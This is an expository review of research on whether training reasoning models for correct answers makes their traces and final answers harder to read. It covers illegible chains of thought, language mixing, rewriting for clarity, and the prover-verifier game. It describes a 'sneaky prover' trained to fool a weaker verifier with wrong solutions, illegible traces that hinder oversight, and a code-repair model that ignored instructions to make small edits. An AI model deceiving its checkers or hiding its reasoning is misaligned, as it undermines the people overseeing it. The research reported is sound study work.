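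After training, the sufficiency of the reasoning had fallen on 17 of the 40 tasks. It improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Where accuracy rose by less, sufficiency fell on 63 percent of tasks.

The overall pattern suggests that accuracy and clarity don't conflict, even though this finding appears to support the complaint. Tasks with larger gains in accuracy also tended to have larger gains in sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.57. In geometry problems, for instance, the trained model wrote out line equations and calculated where the lines met.

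The reasoning got worse mainly on tasks where the model didn't seem to need it. In puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model appears to have learned shortcuts to the answer, and its trace shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. Yu and colleagues checked this by training the model to answer without reasoning. It then scored about 5 points higher on tasks where the traces had become both insufficient and unimportant to the answer, and 18 points lower on the other tasks.

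A vague plan is neither bloated nor compressed, since it leaves out the working instead of repeating it or packing it tightly.

The test is stricter than real life in one respect, because half the time the checker did not see the question, which a chatbot's user would know. A trace that kept referring back to the question could fail the test and still make sense to the user. But the checker was a capable model, so reasoning that was enough for it might not be enough for a school pupil.

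The decline was also easy to prevent. For eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first showed the model example traces that o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. Without examples, sufficiency ended below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached about 0.65 with 64 examples and 0.75 with 512. Final accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent without examples to between 50 and 63 percent with the larger sets. Adding sufficiency to the reward also made the reasoning more usable, with no loss of accuracy. A model's style before reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter a great deal, which is a reason to doubt that all reasoning training affects writing the same way.

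### From these experiments to today's chatbots

Most of this evidence concerns the model's working. In OpenAI's experiment, the contractors judged a single text that contained both the working and the answer, so any repetition that helped the model would also have made the text harder to read. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their results too pessimistic. A reasoning model today can try four methods in its trace and show the user only the best one.

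A study of computer code comes closer to testing what the user receives. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to repair faulty programs, and rewarded it when the repaired program passed its tests. The model reasoned first, but the researchers assessed only the finished program. Although they told it to correct the faulty code and not to rewrite everything from scratch, it learned to rewrite everything.

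A programmer can check a one-line repair at a glance but has to read a new program from beginning to end, so these repairs, though correct, were much harder to verify. In another version, Damani and colleagues multiplied the reward for passing the tests by a second model's estimate of the probability that a person had written the repair. Accuracy still rose from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as with the tests alone, and the size of the changes closely matched that of human repairs. The rewriting was therefore not necessary for accuracy. It occurred because the original reward did not account for the size of the changes, which programmers care about. However, the size of a repair is a much simpler quality than the clarity of an explanation and may be easier to preserve.

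All these experiments also trained a model on a narrow range of tasks, with little or nothing in the reward to keep its writing readable. Kirchner and colleagues used one set of school problems, and Clark and colleagues used one kind of sentence-writing exercise. A commercial chatbot trains on far more varied material, and RLHF continues to reward answers that people like. That should limit the drift away from readable writing, although companies also run reinforcement learning for much longer than 500 steps. We also don't know how model size affects this, because most of the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the GPT-4 model came from an earlier generation.

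## Whether unreadable private reasoning carries over into the answer

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to follow, but people who use chatbots mostly read the final answer, which the model writes afterwards. In July 2026 Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested that the language of the reasoning trace carries over into the final answer. If this is right, reasoning training could make answers harder to read even when the reward doesn't depend on how they are written.

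The slhck.info post about "Claudish" had made a similar guess in June, and its examples show what such a leak might look like. *Have you ever noticed Claudish speech?* (2026) complains that Claude fills documents with refutations of things it never explained, under labels such as "What holds up" and "What was wrong". Suppose a shop owner asks for a summary of last year's sales and gets "The December figure holds up; the seasonal explanation doesn't." That would make sense to someone who had watched the model propose and reject a seasonal explanation in its trace, but the owner never saw that explanation.

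The style of a model's private reasoning could carry over into its answers in two ways. First, training that changes how the model writes its reasoning may also change how it writes everything else, including replies that need no reasoning. Second, the model may copy the style of its reasoning when it answers, because the answer continues the same text and language models tend to match the style of the preceding text.

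### How traces become unreadable

The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on this model and R1, the developers trained a base model with reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples. Half of the reward was for a correct result, and half was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. During training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

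The traces were also hard to read, and some mixed English with Chinese. An invented example would be "Let the price be x, 所以 3x = 4.50, then x 是 1.50". Only someone who reads both languages can follow this easily. DeepSeek thinks the mixing came from the pretraining text, which was mostly in those two languages. If a program checks only the result, training doesn't reward the model for sticking to one language.

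OpenAI's o3 produced stranger text, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which one participant cites in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They doubt that this is an efficient private shorthand, since a shorthand probably wouldn't repeat a word. They think o3's style drifted because nothing kept it close to human habits. Another participant compares traces at that stage of training to their own illegible notes, which do mean something to the person who wrote them. The disagreement matters for Henderson's idea because useful shorthand that carried over into answers might well produce the compressed style people complain about, but there is no particular reason why random drift would.

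Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 reasoning models and had another language model score how illegible their reasoning traces were. Most of them sometimes wrote illegible traces but then gave readable final answers, while the traces of Anthropic's Claude models stayed legible. Accuracy fell by 53 percent when models had to use only the legible parts of their traces, so the illegible parts seem to be of some help in reaching correct answers. Yet when Jose sampled many traces for the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to reach the right answer.

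Some of the illegibility may have come from how the models were hosted. In Jose's paper, R1's traces on a set of graduate-level science questions averaged 4.30 for illegibility, and 29.4 percent of them scored above 7. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the same code with a different company hosting R1, and the average fell to 2.30, with no trace above 5. Numerical precision doesn't seem to explain the gap, since both hosts appear to have used the same precision. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post had also struggled to reproduce the result. The higher figure is therefore a poor guide to how training affects legibility, at least for R1.

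The problem continued after the models of 2025. The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's account of training Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's most notable finding was illegible reasoning in a few of the training environments, where the model worked on a task for a long time. So Claude is no longer a clear exception, at least during training.

### The price of a readable trace

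To stop the mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace.

For an English question, a 200-word trace with 180 English words would earn an extra reward of 0.9, on top of the reward for a correct result. DeepSeek tested this extra reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics, but did worse in coding. DeepSeek calls the coding loss "slight" and shows it in a graph, but doesn't give a figure.

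DeepSeek also trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, readable style before reinforcement learning. It published accuracy scores for the intermediate versions.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After more reasoning training | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
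| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers preferred) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (answers preferred) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

Starting from the readable examples greatly lowered mathematics scores at first, which DeepSeek attributes to having too few examples. Later training recovered most of the loss. The final R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME, and by a wide margin in coding, but remained about 4 points behind on the science questions and 9 behind on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. Making the reasoning readable may explain some of those deficits, but it's impossible to say how much because the two models' training differed in so many other ways.

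The loss can be much larger for people who use other languages. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models problems in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. The models often didn't follow this instruction. For instance, a 32-billion-parameter model derived from R1 almost always reasoned in English when told to use French. The researchers then began the trace for the model with a sentence in the requested language, stating that it would reason in that language. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over all 11 languages, were as follows:

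| Questions | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 46% → 98% | 26% → 17% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42% → 97% | 40% → 33% |
| School mathematics (MGSM) | 94% → 99% | 70% → 72% |

The model's accuracy didn't drop on the easy problems, but it lost about a third of its correct answers on the hardest ones. Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then kept to that language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

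The models did best when they thought in English, even about questions in other languages, probably because they had seen far more reasoning in it. An English speaker can therefore have the most accurate trace and the most readable one at once, but a Thai speaker who wants to read the trace faces a real trade-off. A Thai speaker who only wants the answer doesn't need a Thai trace, as long as the model can keep the two languages separate, thinking in English and then explaining itself in good Thai.

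### Whether the style leaks out

The best evidence that answers can stay readable when the private reasoning isn't comes from Jose's study, where most models wrote illegible reasoning but readable answers. However, the model that scored legibility was checking for text that made no sense, and current complaints are mostly about milder faults. It would probably have rated an answer containing "yeast margin" and "verified red" as legible, so the study could easily have missed small effects of the reasoning on the answers.

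DeepSeek's scores support the same conclusion. The reasoning training between the second and third columns of the table raised the AIME score by 15 points. The model also gained 6 points on AlpacaEval and lost 4 on ArenaHard, two tests in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compares answers to everyday requests. DeepSeek showed it only the final answers, without the traces. The answers' overall appeal therefore stayed roughly the same despite a lot of reasoning training. However, better content could have made up for some loss of clarity, and the language-consistency reward was already helping to keep the traces readable.

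Developers also train reasoning and answers differently. In R1's last stage of training, the reward model for helpfulness judged only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. R1 could keep reasoning in whatever style worked while learning to write answers that the reward model scored highly. R1-Zero had no such training, and the judge rated its answers far lower. The low ratings could reflect messy reasoning carrying over into the answers, but R1-Zero had also never been trained to hold ordinary conversations.

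The best evidence that private reasoning carries over into the answer comes from *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral's report on a family of small models. To make the chat versions reason for longer, the developers mixed long reasoning traces into the training examples. The more traces they added, the better the models did in science and mathematics. But the replies filled up with monologues, second thoughts and changes of direction, which Mistral considered unnatural in a chat model.

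Mistral prints extracts from one such reply, to a competition problem that asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The reply opens with "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step", breaks off twice with "Wait", and includes deliberation about whether the work is finished before arriving at 70. A tidy answer would be much shorter. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) is 56 more than 9b + 7, b + 7 must divide 56. With b above 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

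So the style of notes can certainly end up in replies. But Mistral's chat models learned it by imitating traces, not through rewards for correct answers. Unlike the reasoning versions in the same family, they also seem to have had no separate place for notes, so any thinking they did had to appear in the reply. Their replies were also bloated, whereas people complain that Claudish is too compressed.

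Mistral's reasoning models kept their notes separate from their answers, but the company still found them weaker in conversation. It trained them further on preferred answers, removing the notes before a reward model compared the replies. Scores on chat tests rose substantially for the two larger models. The smallest did not improve much on public tests, although Mistral's own human testers preferred the new version. Training on the answers alone could therefore repair much of the weakness, whatever its cause.

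The Olmo models complicate Henderson's idea too, because Instruct was trained on long reasoning traces, as Think was, yet it wrote more plainly. The comparison of chatbots on mental health questions is also inconclusive. Claude wrote longer sentences with reasoning switched on, possibly because it was copying the style of its trace, but reasoning hardly affected GPT-5.2's reading grade.

Claude's case should make us less sure that odd answers come from odd traces. Its traces were the legible ones in Jose's study, yet its answers are the ones people have nicknamed Claudish. This doesn't refute the idea, because the complaints are about later models than the ones Jose tested, and Anthropic has since seen illegible reasoning in training.

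Answers and traces could also resemble each other without either influencing the other. A length penalty, for instance, encourages terseness in both. Similarly, a model that spends much of its training on code might pick up software engineering vocabulary and use it in both. Deng, the computer scientist who built the Claudish translator, says in the University of Waterloo interview that many Claudish terms come from software engineering, and that Claude's frequent use of them and the way it combines them stand out.

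### How to find out

Copying would be fairly easy to test on an open model. Researchers could let the model write a trace for an ordinary question, then have another program rewrite that trace in plain, complete sentences with the same steps and results. The original model would write one answer after its own trace and another after the plain version. Because the model, the question and the reasoning would be the same, a difference between the answers would have to come from the wording of the trace. A third answer, written after a rewrite that kept the original style, would show whether rewriting itself had an effect.

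Testing for a lasting change from training takes more compute, because researchers would have to train two copies of a model. Both would get the same reward for correct results, and one would get an extra reward for readable traces. That reward might come from REMUL, which rewards traces that other models can continue. Neither copy would be rewarded for the style of its answers, and any length penalty would have to be the same for both. Both would then answer everyday questions without writing a trace first. If the copy trained to write readable traces gave clearer answers, that training must have changed how it writes in general.

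In both tests, non-expert readers should answer questions about what they've read. Developers could also use the results to decide what to change. If models copy from their traces, tidying the traces before the model begins its answer may be enough. If the change is lasting, the traces need to be readable during training. If neither test shows an effect, developers can leave the traces alone and work on the answers.

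### What readers gain from seeing the trace

A user who can't follow an answer might hope to find a fuller explanation in the reasoning trace. Chatbots often display the trace or a summary of it, and companies present this as a form of transparency. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the trace helps users. They preregistered the experiment, putting their predictions on record beforehand, and had 559 people each work with an AI assistant on ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions.

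One group of 187 people saw only the assistant's answers. Another 189 saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. The remaining 183 saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers had predicted that seeing either the summary or the full trace would raise people's scores.

People who saw summaries of the reasoning did no better than people who saw only answers, although they trusted the assistant more and found it more pleasant to use. People who saw full reasoning traces did worse. All three groups greatly overestimated how many problems they had solved, especially those who saw full traces. Further analysis linked this overconfidence to how much people enjoyed using the assistant, not to how much they trusted it.

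The result for summaries is more reliable because that group and the answer-only group used the same model, GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's full traces, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model from the same company. The researchers chose problems on which the two models did equally well, averaging five right out of ten, but gpt-oss-20b's traces could still have been worse than GPT-5's. The button may also have affected the results, since some people might have settled on an answer without pressing it.

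In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the traces that are best for models are also best for people. They used questions about which events happened at the same time, each with a short passage of facts. They trained four small models on R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short, correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. They also showed each kind to a separate group of 25 people, who rated five examples from 1 to 5.

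| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's own traces | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1's traces | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct traces from a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three cases out of four, but people found those traces the hardest to follow and by far the most tiring. The program's traces were the easiest to follow and among the least useful for training. The readability findings are only ratings, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters. A summary of under 100 words raised the rating by more than a point. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should let models reason in whatever way works and produce explanations for users separately.

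Some traces are easier to use than others, however. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models, gave much weaker models a growing share of each trace, and recorded how often they could finish the problem correctly. The score is the average success rate across all the shares. If a weak model solves 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of problems after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of each trace, the score is 50. If it solves 20 percent until it sees the whole trace, and then 80 percent, the score is 35, because most of each trace didn't help.

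More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate of the 12, gpt-oss-120b, ranked second to last for helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which was also among the most accurate, ranked first, so an accurate model can still write helpful traces. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, whose traces Fernandes and colleagues showed to their participants, ranked ninth. Participants might have done better with traces from a higher-ranked model, but the traces that helped weak models tended to be long, and people may not have the patience to read them.

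Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether reward models give higher scores to the more helpful traces. The scores from two reward models correlated weakly and negatively with helpfulness, at −0.30 and −0.26. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the correlations shrank to −0.09 and −0.08, so the scores seem to have depended mainly on whether a trace was correct. A developer who wants traces that others can follow can't rely on an ordinary reward model to score them higher.

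## Asking for clearer answers: prompts and rewriting

A user who can't follow an answer can ask for a clearer one. They can name the reader ("explain this to a 12-year-old"), set rules for the writing ("no jargon, no metaphors"), or have a model rewrite a finished answer. None of this changes the model, so if a request is enough to get clear and accurate answers, reasoning training can't have removed the model's ability to write them, though it may have changed how the model writes by default.

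### Naming the reader

Naming a reader in the prompt needn't affect accuracy. The reason ice floats doesn't depend on who asks, and a reasoning model can work out the answer in its trace before explaining it. But the model might simplify by leaving out facts the reader needs, or misjudge what the reader already knows.

For *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" It wrote three explanations for each question, for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, human judges read the explanations without knowing the intended level and chose the level each one suited. The majority choice matched the intended level only about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The judges placed most of the explanations at high school level.

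For comparison, the researchers searched the web for explanations written by people, taking simple ones from a Reddit forum and advanced ones from research papers. Across 40 questions, the level the judges chose matched the intended level for 79 percent of these explanations.

Joshi and colleagues also asked adults at each level of education whether an explanation taught them something new and connected it to something they already knew. GPT-4's explanations did about 20 percent worse than those from the web, even though the researchers used only ones whose level the judges had recognised. Physics graduates were the hardest to satisfy, finding GPT-4's graduate-level explanations useful for only 19 percent of the questions. People with only an elementary education, who most need plain answers, often found GPT-4's explanations useful.

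The researchers also calculated the Flesch reading ease of explanations by four models, on a scale where a higher score means easier text.

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No level given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's answers | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

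By a common interpretation of this scale, a text for sixth-graders should score above 80, and none of the elementary explanations came close on average. The model trained on R1's answers hardly adjusted its writing. That fits the complaint about reasoning training, but the evidence comes from one small model that differs from the others in several ways. In the RepQA study, OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model, wrote even more simply than it was told to.

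More recent models still have trouble with fine distinctions between readers. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave models 98 science questions with expert-written reports and asked for five versions of each answer, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of unfamiliar words with each step up in expertise for 46 percent of the questions with reasoning on and 33 percent with it off. GPT-5.1 did so for 5 percent.

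This test is demanding, because a model that got each of the four steps right 80 percent of the time would get all four right for only 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of the questions. The models did best at the simpler end, where the share of unfamiliar words rose between the versions for a college student and a junior PhD student for 88 to 100 percent of the questions, depending on the model. Few human writers could say how an answer for a postdoctoral researcher should differ from one for a senior researcher.

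Panigrahi and August had 16 people, mostly with scientific backgrounds, read about unfamiliar topics using a chatbot with a slider for complexity. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six could hardly tell some neighbouring levels apart.

In an earlier study, readers did no better than chance at identifying the reading level a model had been asked to write at. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024), in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, had models classify texts and explain each decision at one of four levels, from sixth grade to college. Five annotators read 200 explanations of whether a social media post was hateful and identified the requested level 23.7 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The levels had little room to differ, because every explanation was meant to be three sentences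 long and the subject needs few technical terms.

In the same study, asking for a simpler explanation usually didn't make the models' decisions less accurate. On three of the four sets of texts, each model's accuracy varied by less than four points across the requested levels, with no consistent direction. On the fourth, a collection of abusive posts, three of the four models were 4 to 5 points less accurate when explaining to a sixth-grader than to a college student. Two of those results are doubtful because the researchers had to discard many badly formatted responses, but Llama 3's accuracy also fell, from 60.6 to 55.6 percent.

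### Setting rules for the writing

A rule about wording is more specific than a reading level, so it may be easier for a model to follow. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tested ways to reduce models' use of epanorthosis, which rejects a description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that Graphite found a broader group of such contrasts, including "rather than" and "not just", about 12 times as often in GPT-6 Astra's articles as in human ones.

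Boggia's tests used speeches, advertising and argumentative essays in Italian. The rates below are per 10,000 words. The starting rates differ because the tests used different prompts and, in some cases, different models.

| Method | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | A longer prompt |
| One-line instruction, essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | A longer prompt |
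| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 | Six drafts per answer |
| Rewriting the finished text | 59.9 | 0.0 | A second pass |
| Training on preferred and rejected texts | 60.3 | 68.9 | 570 pairs and a training run |
| Training on plain texts only | 75.4 | 1.7 | 797 pairs and a training run |

The instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the construction brought three Claude models close to the human rates of about 14 for speeches and 12 for essays. The two larger models stopped using the construction altogether. In advertising, the rate fell by about half, but that could be chance because there were so few texts. Training on preferred and rejected texts increased use of the construction. Training on plain texts nearly eliminated it, and Boggia could then reduce the strength of that training to bring the rate in essays back up to the human level.

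None of these tests measured whether the answers kept their content, and some corrections matter. "These tablets won't cure the infection; they only bring down the fever" contains a warning that a patient needs, but a model told to avoid the construction might write only "These tablets bring down the fever." The rule may not be useful for ordinary answers either. In a small English comparison, Boggia found that Claude models used the construction only about a fifth as often as people did in informal answers to questions.

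Rules can also interfere with solving the problem. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems a model had already solved, turned features of each correct answer into five rules covering method, length, style, keywords and structure, and gave the model the same problems with the rules added. Although its original answers already met these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 96.7 percent of the mathematics problems the second time, 92.6 percent of the programming problems and 85 percent of the questions that required combining several facts.

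These figures exaggerate the damage. The researchers tested each model only on problems it had already solved, so its score could fall but not rise, and they left out problems that the rules might have helped it solve. On mathematics, about half of the loss occurred even without the rules. Six models failed an average of 5.4 percent of the problems they had already solved when the wording was merely longer, and 10.6 percent when the rules were added. Some of the remaining failures, especially by reasoning models, were correct solutions in the wrong format.

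Still, the results are a reason to solve the problem first and then improve the writing. Telling the models to do this in a single response didn't reliably help, but Qi, Peng and colleagues didn't test a separate rewrite.

### Whether reasoning helps a model follow instructions

Prompts would be a poor remedy for the side effects of reasoning training if that training made models worse at following style instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-following with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing rules that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words". Telling models to reason step by step reduced their compliance in 13 of 14 cases, with Llama 3 8B falling from 75.2 to 59.0 percent. Some models missed simple rules while working on the content, or broke them by adding unrequested explanations.

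The differences were much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 90.6 percent of the rules with reasoning off and 90.2 percent with it on. DeepSeek-V3 followed 85.2 percent, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, followed 83.3 percent.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, switched reasoning on and off in nine open models. Reasoning lowered the share of IFEval prompts that five Qwen3 models followed completely by 0.6 to 3.5 points. In four Tencent Hunyuan models, it raised the share by up to 3.3 points or left it unchanged. Yet 10 to 24 percent of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse, depending on the model. Reasoning helped the models follow rules that require planning, such as those about counts or the structure of a whole response, but made them worse at following rules about exact form, which a stray word or comma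 can break. In the Qwen3 models, compliance with these exact rules fell by 8.5 points overall, but by only about 2 points when the answers with and without reasoning were similar in length. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from cases where reasoning changed the answer's length.

Panigrahi and August's comparison is closer to what users want, such as writing for a beginner, than a test of avoiding commas is. Its results are also mixed. With reasoning on, Claude more often increased the share of unfamiliar words in the right order, but it less often increased the number of facts in the right order (33 percent of questions, down from 43).

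Reasoning might help more if models used it to check their drafts. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that when Qwen3 and DeepSeek models reasoned about a writing task, they mostly set subgoals and rarely checked or revised their work, though they often do so in mathematics. Prompting a model to review its answer can help, but not always. When Li and colleagues tried this, Qwen2.5 7B's score on IFEval rose from 57.7 to 74.3 percent, while DeepSeek-V3's score on a harder test of combined rules fell from 71.1 to 65.2.

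### Rewriting a finished answer

Rewriting an answer in a second pass separates solving the problem from explaining the answer clearly. The first answer is already complete, so the rewrite can't affect the reasoning that produced it, and the user can go back to the original. The rewrite can still introduce errors.

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) tested whether simplifying text with a language model helps readers, in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. They used a Gemini model to rewrite 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, improving the prompt over 824 automated rounds without retraining the model. They then randomly assigned 4,563 adults without expertise in the subject to read the originals, the rewrites or both, and tested them with multiple-choice questions.

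Readers of the originals got 44.3 percent of the questions right, and readers of the rewrites got 48.2 percent. The gain was largest for medical research papers, at 14.6 points. The overall gain was about the same when people had to answer from memory. Even with the rewrites, people missed more than half the questions, though many may have been hurrying through a paid survey.

The Navy recruits in Duffy and U'Ren's experiments gained almost nothing from simpler words and sentences. The Gemini rewrites may have helped more because they also explained technical terms. The largest gain, 38 points on one question, was on a passage whose rewrite described emphysema as a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs and fibrosis as scarring.

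That rewrite also changed a fact. The original called the lung disease "increasingly recognized", while the rewrite said it was "becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it. The question was about what happens to the lungs, so the mistake couldn't affect the score.

Rewrites can also lose the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by language models with the scientific texts they were based on. They looked for changes such as turning "the drug helped 60 percent of patients in the trial" into "the drug helps patients". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries. That number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, so a general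 request for accuracy evidently doesn't prevent the problem, at least with that model. Claude's summaries were not significantly broader than the originals.

Rewriting a text in simpler language can lose content even when the goal isn't to shorten it, and the risk seems to grow as the target reading level falls. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained to rewrite texts for language learners strayed further from the original meaning at lower levels, especially with scientific texts. Models also simplify in different ways. When Githinji and colleagues asked their two models to label the changes they had made to medical abstracts, Mistral tended to label its changes as omitted details, while Qwen tended to label its changes as added explanations. Both kinds of change were more common in the rewrites that scored below average.

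### A worked example

Suppose a homeowner owes £150,000 on a mortgage and asks whether they can use a £20,000 inheritance to pay some of it off. A chatbot answers:

> The early repayment charge would be small. Until 31 March 2028, it is 3% of anything you overpay above 10% of the balance each year. On a £150,000 balance, you can overpay £15,000 without a charge, so overpaying £20,000 would cost you £150 (3% of the extra £5,000), assuming you haven't already made overpayments this year. Paying £15,000 now and £5,000 in January would avoid the charge.

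"ERC" stands for early repayment charge, a fee for paying off a loan ahead of schedule. The answer is correct if those are the lender's terms, but many homeowners wouldn't know what to do next. They could ask for a rewrite with a prompt that names the reader and the purpose:

> Rewrite this for someone who has a mortgage but has never read its terms. They need to decide whether to pay in £20,000 now. Start with what they can do, explain any banking terms, and keep every figure, date and condition.

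The model might then write:

> You can pay in the £20,000 now, but your lender would charge you £150. Each year it lets you pay off 10% of what you owe without a charge. You owe £150,000, so you can pay off £15,000 for free. It charges 3% of anything above that, and 3% of the other £5,000 is £150. You can avoid the charge by paying £15,000 now and £5,000 in January, when you get a new allowance.

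This is about twice as long and much easier to act on. We can check it with a method from Guidroz and colleagues, who had a model split each original into separate claims and look for each one in the rewrite.

| Claim in the original | In the rewrite? |
|---|---|
| The charge is 3% of anything over the allowance | Yes |
| The allowance is 10% a year | Yes |
| £5,000 is over the allowance, which costs £150 | Yes |
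| Paying part of the money in January avoids the charge | Yes |
| The charge applies until 31 March 2028 | No |
| The sums assume no earlier overpayments this year | No |

The rewrite leaves out a date and a condition, although the prompt told the model to keep both. Without the condition, the homeowner could end up paying a charge. If they had already paid off an extra £6,000 this year, only £9,000 of the allowance would be left, so following the advice to pay £15,000 now would put them £6,000 over and they would owe £180. Adding two sentences would fix this: "This assumes you haven't made any other extra payments this year. The charge ends on 31 March 2028."

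The check should also cover claims that the rewrite added. The £15,000 figure is new, but it follows from the original because it is 10 percent of £150,000. The rewrite also states that a new allowance starts in January, which the original only implied, so the homeowner should check this in the mortgage terms. If the lender's year starts in April, both versions are wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

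## Training models to be clear, and the cost in accuracy

A prompt for clearer writing helps only the people who think to use one, and they still have to check that the new version has kept all the facts. A developer could instead reward clear writing during training, so everyone gets it by default. If this always made the model less accurate, the complaint's third premise would be right, and users would have to choose between accurate mathematics and clear prose.

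The invented scores below for three versions of one model show how researchers measure this loss of accuracy, called the legibility tax. The last column is the share of solutions that readers correctly judge to be right or wrong.

| Version | Problems solved | Solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 80% |
| Trained only for correct answers | 85% | 60% |
| Trained for correct and legible answers | 70% | 85% |

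The version trained for both correctness and clarity does better on both than the original model. But it solves 70 percent of the problems, while the version trained only for correct answers solves 85 percent, so the legibility tax is 15 points.

The size of the tax depends on the training method. If a better method produced a version that scored 85 percent in both columns, the tax would be zero. A single experiment that finds no loss can therefore show that clarity is possible on that kind of problem without losing accuracy. If an experiment does find a loss, that shows only that the method it used reduced accuracy.

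### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues, who got unintelligible solutions when they trained a model only for correctness, also tried a method designed to keep solutions legible. In their prover-verifier game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions to the same kind of school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, reads each problem and solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who couldn't solve the problem alone but might be able to check someone else's working.

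The prover's prompt assigns it one of two roles. The helpful prover should write a correct solution that gets a high score from the verifier, while the sneaky prover should write a wrong solution that also gets a high score.

Suppose Ana has 9 marbles, and Tom has 5 fewer than twice as many. A helpful solution might be "Twice Ana's 9 marbles is 18, and 5 fewer than that is 13." A sneaky one might be "Five fewer than Ana's 9 marbles is 4, and twice that is 8." Both calculations in the sneaky solution are correct, but they don't match the wording of the problem, which calls for doubling first. One of the sneaky solutions that Kirchner and colleagues print has this kind of flaw.

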